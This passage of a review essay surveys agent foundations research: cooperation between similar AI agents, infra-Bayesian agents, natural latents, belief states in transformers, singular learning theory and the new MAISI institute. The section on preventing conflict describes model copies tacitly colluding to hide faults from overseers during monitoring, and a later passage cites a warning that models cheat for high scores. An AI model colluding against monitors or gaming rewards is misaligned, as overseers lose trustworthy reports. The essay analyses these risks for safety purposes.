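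The theory requires agents to start with the same beliefs, which is a serious restriction because the agents may have different makers. Neither device can run exactly on a computer, so real systems could at best approximate them.

### What the agents converge to

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in repeated games where the players know the payoffs and see every move, their agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can by its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Mutual cooperation between twins can meet this definition even in a single prisoner's dilemma, where it is never a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection can meet it too, so the theorem doesn't predict that the agents will cooperate.

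The guarantee is much weaker if the agents see only part of what happens and have to learn the payoffs. Any deterministic behaviour can then be an equilibrium, given the right beliefs. An agent convinced that any change in its habits would be disastrous will never change them, so it never discovers its mistake. A sufficiently curious agent might discover it, and the team suggests better methods of exploration could help.

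In this setting, an ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate if it wrongly believes that its own move causes its opponent to copy it. The Google agent cooperates too, but its belief is more accurate because it treats its move as evidence about a similar agent. The difference would matter in a situation where the two beliefs led to different actions.

### How much came from agent foundations

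Meulemans and colleagues credit Demski and Garrabrant with the view of an agent as part of its environment. They build on AIXI, which their co-author Marcus Hutter invented. For their equilibria, they draw on Kalai and Lehrer and on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who studied equilibria in which players' choices depend on one another. One member of the team has also mentioned the group's own neuroscience-inspired experiments on systems that predict their own actions.

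Much of this comes from economics, philosophy and the theory of AI. But reflective oracles are a mathematical result from agent foundations, and the Google team adapted the proofs to a new kind of agent. Agent foundations has therefore contributed a theorem as well as a concept, which is more than it has yet contributed to biology. About ten years passed between MIRI's work on the oracles and Google's use of them.

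It is harder to tell how much the team needed the help. Wyeth and Hutter developed a similar joint predictor of actions and observations at about the same time, which suggests that anyone working with these tools might soon have thought of the idea. But the tools had to exist first, and mutual prediction would have been a much harder problem without them.

### Experiments with trained agents

In February 2026 some of the same researchers reported experiments with small neural networks in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). They trained the networks to play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gained 1 point a round for mutual cooperation and nothing for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector gained 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

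Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a player with a fixed strategy. That strategy consisted of five randomly set probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The networks had to infer from the play what kind of opponent they had.

One of the two training methods, Predictive Policy Improvement, is inspired by the 2025 theory. A network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds for each option and shifts its predicted move towards the option with the higher simulated reward. The researchers first trained the network on 200,000 games between random players. Then, in each of 30 phases, they collected 20,000 new games and retrained the network from scratch on all the games so far. The network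 thus learned to predict its own improved play. The other method, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning that doesn't use a model to predict the game.

Networks trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if the researchers removed the random players from training, or told the networks whom they were facing. Weis and colleagues explain this by a process that ran in stages when they trained the networks separately for each:

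- A network that meets many different strangers learns to identify its opponent during the game and adapt to it.
- This makes it open to extortion. A new network, trained only against a frozen copy of the adaptive one, learned to make cooperation the other's best reply while keeping the larger share. With A2C the new network got about 1.25 points a round, more than it would have got from mutual cooperation.
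- When two extortioners played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and further training strengthened the effect. With A2C, however, some pairs later went back to defecting.

The results are only weak evidence for the 2025 theory. A2C also produced cooperation, so the networks didn't need to predict their own actions to cooperate. The networks also had 100 rounds in which to influence each other, whereas twins who reason from their similarity can cooperate in a single round without influencing each other.

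Networks that were told they were facing another learner defected, whereas in the theory, an agent that knows it is facing its copy cooperates. The finding is consistent with the theory because the networks learned separately and weren't told that their opponents reasoned as they did. A better test would have exact copies play single rounds, and compare copies that know they are facing a copy with copies that don't.

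Weis and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions, their training method has stable points, where no small change would help a network predict the games that its own predictions bring about. If the networks' models were perfect, these points would correspond to the equilibria of the 2025 theory. But they don't prove that training will reach such a point, or that the players will cooperate there.

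### Preventing conflict or helping AIs collude

Meulemans and colleagues expect people to deploy vast numbers of agents built on the same few models, and hope that agents aware of their similarity could coordinate with very little communication. AIs negotiating for rival companies or governments might then avoid conflicts that would leave both sides worse off. This is a benefit because mutual defection in the first example leaves each player with a third of what they could have had.

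But cooperation between the players isn't always good for everyone else. In the original prisoner's dilemma story, two suspects are held in separate cells, and if they cooperate by staying silent, the police can't prove the more serious crime. Suppose an AI company uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work, and both would prefer certain faults to go unreported. Each could expect the other to keep quiet without exchanging any messages about it, so a person reading their messages would find no sign of a plan.

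Neither Google paper tests this, and it would happen only if the models' goals conflicted with their overseers'. The earlier arithmetic suggests that overseers could make it less likely by rewarding an agent for reporting the other. If the reward raised a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 9, the agents would have to be 82% sure of matching before they cooperated, instead of 71%. Such a reward wouldn't work on exact copies, because neither would expect to be the only one to defect. Using an unrelated model as the checker would be safer, provided the two hadn't learned to reason alike from similar training.

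In the experiments, the networks cooperated with opponents that adapted to them, but early in training they were already defecting heavily against fixed strategies that didn't roughly resemble tit-for-tat. Agents trained this way might cooperate with one another and still exploit people or simpler programs that can't retaliate.

So the same ability could help when people want the agents to agree, but do harm when people rely on them to oppose each other. The second case seems more pressing for AI safety now, because developers already depend on AI models to monitor other models.

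### A working infra-Bayesian agent

Infra-Bayesianism has also begun to produce working programs, though much simpler ones. Kosoy has declined to discuss practical versions in public, but a group in a research mentoring programme has published one with its code. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first proof of concept for an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent.

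The agent distinguishes ordinary uncertainty, for which it has probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, for which it has no good basis for choosing any. It averages over the first and assumes the worst about the second. It values a plan at

$$\min_{(s,\,\mu,\,b)} \big[\, s\,E_\mu(\text{reward}) + b \,\big]$$

Here *μ* is one of the probability distributions the agent considers possible, *s* is a weight, and *b* is a fixed amount. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent adds to *b* what it would have earned in them. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it made at the start. Other methods already plan for the worst case, so the new part is how the agent represents and updates its beliefs.

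Aryal and colleagues checked that the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when it has no Knightian uncertainty. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking only the opaque box is worth 10*p* dollars and taking both is worth 11 − 10*p*, so taking one box is better when *p* is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly throughout. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and an EDT agent would have made the same choices.

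The most informative test has two levers, one of which gives 1 point 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better lever sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent treats whether the world is risky as Knightian uncertainty, meaning it assigns no probability to it, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. In the table, regret is how many fewer points an agent could expect to score than a player who knew everything from the start.

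| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the danger, and no better than one that is right. But a Bayesian agent wouldn't need a nearly correct estimate of the danger to do as well. The regrets imply that in a risky world the dangerous lever causes a catastrophe about once in 100 pulls, which lowers its average reward by 10 points a pull. Without catastrophes, it earns only 0.4 points a pull more than the other lever. So a Bayesian agent that knew these rewards would avoid the dangerous lever if it thought the chance of a risky world was above about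 4%. Aryal and colleagues didn't test a Bayesian agent with a moderate estimate, such as 50%.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up nearly all the extra reward. That might be justified if a catastrophe would be permanent, but an agent that always assumed the worst would be of little use for most work.

The program handles only problems in which an agent's choices don't affect the situation it faces next, and it can consider only a small number of hypotheses. Its regret also grows linearly with the number of rounds. The group has begun work on problems with several steps, but nobody has yet combined the method with a large neural network, the step at which Wyeth expected most of the theorems to stop holding.

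## What has come back to AI alignment

Ideas from agent foundations have reached machine learning and, more loosely, biology. For this to help alignment directly, someone in those fields would have to improve an idea or expose a flaw in it, and alignment researchers would then have to use the result. There is no clear case of this so far. Richens and colleagues' method for recovering an agent's world model from its choices might one day help people oversee AI systems, but they tried it only on simple simulated agents. Google's work on cooperation between similar agents is relevant to anyone who uses one copy of a model to monitor another, but it doesn't include a method for preventing collusion.

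Alignment researchers have had more success with theories taken directly from physics and mathematics. They have also tried to use one of their own theories in practice.

### An image editor based on natural latents

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had a definition of natural latents (summary variables that different minds should share) that could handle approximate cases. They decided to test it in practice by building a product, so that users' reactions would help them correct the theory. Wentworth describes the attempt in *The Plan − 2024 Update*.

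Wentworth and Lorell's product was an image editor. They took a standard image-generating network and tried to find natural latents among its internal variables, which a user could then change. If natural latents match human concepts, changing one should feel like changing something in the picture, such as the position of someone's head. They took the easiest and crudest option at every step, hoping that it would either work or fail in a way that taught them something. After three or four months the editor didn't work very well, and they had learned little from it. Wentworth now calls the project "a pretty major mistake".

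Taking so many shortcuts made the failure hard to interpret. If a project takes ten shortcuts and each has a 10% chance of ruining the result, the project will fail about 65% of the time even if its theory is correct. The editor's failure is therefore only weak evidence against natural latents, but the theory still has had no practical success.

In 2022 Wentworth had reported that a similar calculation worked quite well on a small image generator that produced handwritten digits. At the time, Wentworth was satisfied if the calculation could move anything in a natural way. Wentworth says the editor did about as well as that earlier experiment, but by then the aim was to move one particular person's head.

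Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate fluids have to decide which summary variables to track at each scale, and with a theory for choosing these variables, simulations could need much less computation. The work has produced nothing notable yet.

One reader asked why they hadn't worked with researchers in artificial life or computational biology, who already try to connect theories of agency with real systems. Wentworth agreed that systems biology is one of the main fields where the tools should apply, but he didn't think those other fields had done much to close the gap between theory and practice.

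Readers also questioned the choice of images over text, since the AI systems that most worry people are language models. Wentworth chose images because words are already human abstractions, whereas a network trained on pixels has to learn to pick out objects on its own, which is the process the theory is meant to explain. One reader replied that pixels are a mess and that text corresponds much more neatly to human concepts. Wentworth seems right that images are the better test of the theory. But a method developed on images could help check language models only after someone showed that it worked on them.

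### Belief states inside transformers

Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that began with the study of how well anyone can predict a chaotic system. According to the theory, a good predictor must know how a source of data works and keep estimating which hidden state the source is in.

For example, suppose a source repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. A listener who knows this but joins partway through has to work out where in the cycle the source is. If the first two digits they hear are 0 and 1, the random digit must come next. If they are 1 and 0, either could have been the random one, so the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit has a 50% chance of being 0 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 only in the first. A listener who remembered only the forecast for the next digit could not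 distinguish the two cases.

A belief state is a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states. After the listener sees a symbol *x*, it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

For each pair of states, the table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that the source, starting in the first, will produce *x* and move to the second. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

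Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer would learn to represent these beliefs even if it was trained only to predict the next symbol. They also predicted how it would arrange them. If a source has three hidden states, each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For a source called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

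The researchers trained a small transformer on symbols from Mess3 and recorded its internal activity as 64 numbers for each position in a sequence. Linear regression found a two-dimensional slice of this activity in which the points formed the predicted fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't always produce a fractal.

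A second source produced two random bits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between points inside the network closely followed distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not distances between next-bit forecasts (0.31). So the network kept information it would need only later, as the listener in the first example has to.

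An experiment confirmed this precise and surprising prediction, which is more than agent foundations has achieved in biology. It would be the highest grade of transfer if agent foundations had supplied the theory, but physicists did. The fields are linked mainly through people. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who co-wrote the paper, took part in the 2023 dialogue about how to expand agent foundations.

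### From toy sources to language models

The 2024 experiments used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. A full belief state for ordinary text wouldn't fit inside any transformer, so the model would have to compress it. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the networks used the beliefs they represented. Later work has partly addressed both points.

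*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how a transformer could compute such beliefs when its attention, which combines information from earlier positions, can't follow the ideal updating rule exactly.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studied compression by combining the output of five independent sources into single tokens, with nothing in the data to show that there were five. A network could track every combination of hidden states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each source separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network needed 11 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in its activity, compared with the 135 it would have needed if it had tracked every combination. Networks started by tracking the sources separately even when random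 noise in the tokens made this less accurate, and used more dimensions only later in training.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, November 2026) extended this to agents that respond to each other. Ehrlich and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the joint behaviour of two simple automata, each of which received the other's output. The network represented its beliefs about each automaton separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. To check that the network used these beliefs, they replaced its belief about one automaton with a belief from a different sequence. Its forecasts moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This didn't work for every pair of automata they tried.

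Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint behaviour of two variables can be described as two agents interacting, so finding two sets of beliefs in a network doesn't show that two agents produced the data. The two-agent description simplifies some behaviours more than others. If each automaton has three hidden states and one automaton has two possible actions, beliefs about the whole system take up to 17 dimensions, but separate beliefs take only 7. McGregor and colleagues had no way to say when treating a system as an agent is more useful than not, and measuring this reduction in dimensions might be a first step towards one.

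Evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 promising groups of features in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, but calls this preliminary because features can form the right shape without representing beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that large models form the predicted geometry when given a sequence to continue in the prompt. The sources chosen for the tests were fairly simple, and the paper warns that linear regression can find structure that isn't there. It also says that the interventions may have worked only by changing the model's forecast of the next token.

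So far, researchers can read beliefs reliably only if they already know what the hidden states are. Someone checking a deployed model for dangerous plans would not know them.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory comes from mathematical statistics. It deals with models in which many different settings of the internal numbers, or weights, perform equally well, as they do in neural networks. The theory measures how much room there is around a good solution. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose error is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

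$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a lower value means a solution that is simpler in effect.

In a model with a single weight *w* and two perfect solutions, the error might be the square of the distance from the solution near the first, and the fourth power near the second. To keep the error below 0.0001, the weight has to be within 0.01 of the first solution but only within 0.1 of the second. That range is ten times as wide around the second solution, whose learning coefficient is 1/4 instead of 1/2. After about 10,000 examples, a Bayesian learner that began with no preference would put roughly ten times as much probability on the second solution as on the first, though both fit the data perfectly.

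Researchers can't calculate the coefficient exactly for a large network, so they estimate it by sampling weights near the current ones. Changes in the estimate during training can reveal that the network is reorganising itself even when its error is falling smoothly. Timaeus, an organisation that set out to apply the theory to alignment, calls its work on this developmental interpretability.

Wentworth wrote in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that this theory, or something like it, is probably necessary for understanding what networks learn, but that it doesn't explain how a network represents the structure of the world.

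The main objection, which a commenter raised against Wentworth, is that the basic theory describes a Bayesian learner and not gradient descent, which searches only near its current position. If gradient descent starts beside the narrower valley in the example, it will end up there however wide the other valley is.

Subset parity shows how large the difference can be. A network receives a row of bits and must determine whether an odd number of them are 1, counting only certain positions that it has to learn. A network that has learned all but one of these positions still does no better than guessing, so training has no gradual slope to follow. The commenter suspected that what a network can learn depends mostly on the paths between valleys, but hadn't worked out the mathematics or tested the idea.

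The objection applies most strongly to predictions about which solution training will reach. It applies less to using the coefficient as a measurement, because the amount of room around a network's current weights doesn't depend on how training reached them.

### Whether developers use any of this

In a 2026 announcement, the nonprofit Resolution says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. Resolution has a reason to stress this gap, since it hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million to close it. But its judgement also covers Timaeus, which is joining Resolution along with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution mentions Simplex, the group behind much of the work on belief states, as another organisation in the field.

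Resolution also describes Timaeus's programme as one of the few that connect pure theory with applications to models of a billion parameters or more. The tools can therefore run on fairly large networks, but there is no sign that any developer has changed its training or safety checks because of singular learning theory, belief-state geometry or natural latents. Resolution suggests that one reason is that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training but can't determine what behaviour to aim for.

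By contrast, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's outputs guide its training. Paul Christiano helped invent it at OpenAI. But in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) warn that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. Developers therefore still have a use for theory, if it can be made to work on large models.

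### Using AI for agent foundations

In a March 2026 LessWrong post, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, someone asked whether AI could help with theoretical safety work. A collaborator of David Lorell, who tries to hand tasks to language models about once a day, answered that the models were good at finding known facts and writing code, and could occasionally finish a proof that was conceptually simple but technically difficult. For anything new, the collaborator found them "almost always useless", because they produced sentences that sounded relevant but didn't make sense.

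Since then AI has solved some very hard mathematical problems. In September OpenAI said that its AI had solved a long-standing grand challenge about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, though some mathematicians raised questions about cheating (Kahn, *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*, 2026). Later that month, WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model, which the company had started training only on 28 August, had solved more than 100 world-class problems.

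Newer reports from agent foundations are less dramatic. When another reader asked about two later models, Fable and Sol, one researcher replied "Jury's still out". The researcher was still testing them and had found them better at things earlier models could already do. The reader had noticed no significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing. Neither person described an AI producing a useful new concept, and neither had used the internal model behind the September results.

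These reports are consistent with the mathematical results because the tasks are different. The Navier-Stokes equations are almost two centuries old and mathematicians agree on what they mean, but a researcher who asks an AI what an agent is has no agreed statement of the problem to give it.

The clearest benefit so far is in programming. According to the same discussion, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sped up the group's coding dramatically but had mediocre taste. It could write and run simple empirical tests well. That ability may help work on natural latents more than better proofs would, since Wentworth and Lorell worked for months on their image editor and a missing theorem wasn't the reason it failed.

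### Definitions as the bottleneck

If AI can prove most well-specified statements, theorists will have to spend more of their effort deciding which statements are worth proving. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says AI models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

Many mathematicians agreed when *Understanding AI* interviewed more than 20 of them in July for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Several expected AI to be poor at inventing definitions and frameworks. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was sceptical of this prediction, pointing out that people had first said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it might win contests but never do research. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, had said in February that he hadn't seen a language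 model produce a genuinely new concept, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026).

Both sets of doubts came before the September results. Mathematicians often have to invent a new object to solve an old problem, so an AI that solves many old problems may already be doing some of what the doubters thought it couldn't do. Tsimerman's argument from past mistakes is a good reason not to rely on a permanent human advantage, but it doesn't show that AI can already choose definitions for a subject as unsettled as agency.

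Proofs can also help people choose between definitions, as they did for computation in the 1930s. An AI could check whether rival definitions of an agent are equivalent, or show that one is too broad because it counts even doorstops as agents. Suppose one candidate definition in 50 is good. A researcher who needs a month to examine each candidate will take about four years on average to find a good one. If an AI can examine each candidate overnight, the search will take about seven weeks on average.

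This works only if proof alone can identify a bad definition, and often it can't. Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators is valid, but their "model" is only a fixed response to each state. Someone had to compare that definition with what people mean by the word to notice the problem. A definition of a natural latent likewise has to pick out the concepts that people and machines really use, and whether it does is an empirical question. So definitions probably are the bottleneck in agent foundations, but recognising a good one is at least as hard as thinking of it.

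Resolution plans to use proofs and experiments as two separate filters for AI-generated research. It expects its theories to be too simplified for a proof alone to give full confidence. It also warns that when work depends on good judgement, some of an AI's mistakes will be very hard to catch.

### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

Tsimerman has decided to bring other mathematicians into the search for the missing ideas. In September 2026 he founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch, who in 2020 had rated agent foundations 3 out of 10 for helpfulness. Tsimerman is MAISI's scientific director.

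MAISI aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for measuring the risks of AI and to encourage ways of dealing with them (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman says that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working on such problems. One of his main questions is how to work out from the numbers inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. Researchers on belief states and natural latents are trying to do something close to this, though MAISI hasn't committed to either theory.

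The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, starting in January 2027. It will run seminars and working groups, as a university department would, and teach newcomers the existing theories first. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that it is also hiring theorists from computer science, physics and other fields. Its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, a US funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and the institute is looking for more funding.

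Thirty people would be a large addition to agent foundations and neighbouring fields, which had at most 23 full-time researchers in 2025 by Arb Research's estimates. But a visitor who stays for one semester may have time to do little more than learn what the problems are, and newcomers could become absorbed in attractive puzzles with little connection to AI risk, as Ammann had seen happen.

MAISI will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow. Tsimerman says he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem first. This openness is nearly the opposite of MIRI's policy of keeping results private. It also lets AI developers see any idea that improves capability as soon as safety researchers do. Resolution also intends to publish quickly, but only after checking whether a result could be misused.

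The institute is independent of any company but will have close ties to AI developers. In July Tsimerman announced he was joining OpenAI's safety team. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he thought the best place to work on safety was inside a machine learning lab. According to Jackson, he then founded MAISI instead. Tsimerman says it will work with OpenAI, other developers and safety organisations, Jackson reports. Hemmadi writes that the visiting mathematicians are meant to learn from the people who build the most advanced models.

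Those contacts could let the mathematicians try their ideas on large models, which most alignment theorists have had no way to do. They could also make it awkward to criticise the companies that provide access. Resolution decided against joining an AI company partly because it might find only obstacles to alignment and want to say so loudly. MAISI's outside funding gives it some of the same freedom to criticise, as long as its research doesn't come to depend on models that a developer can withdraw.
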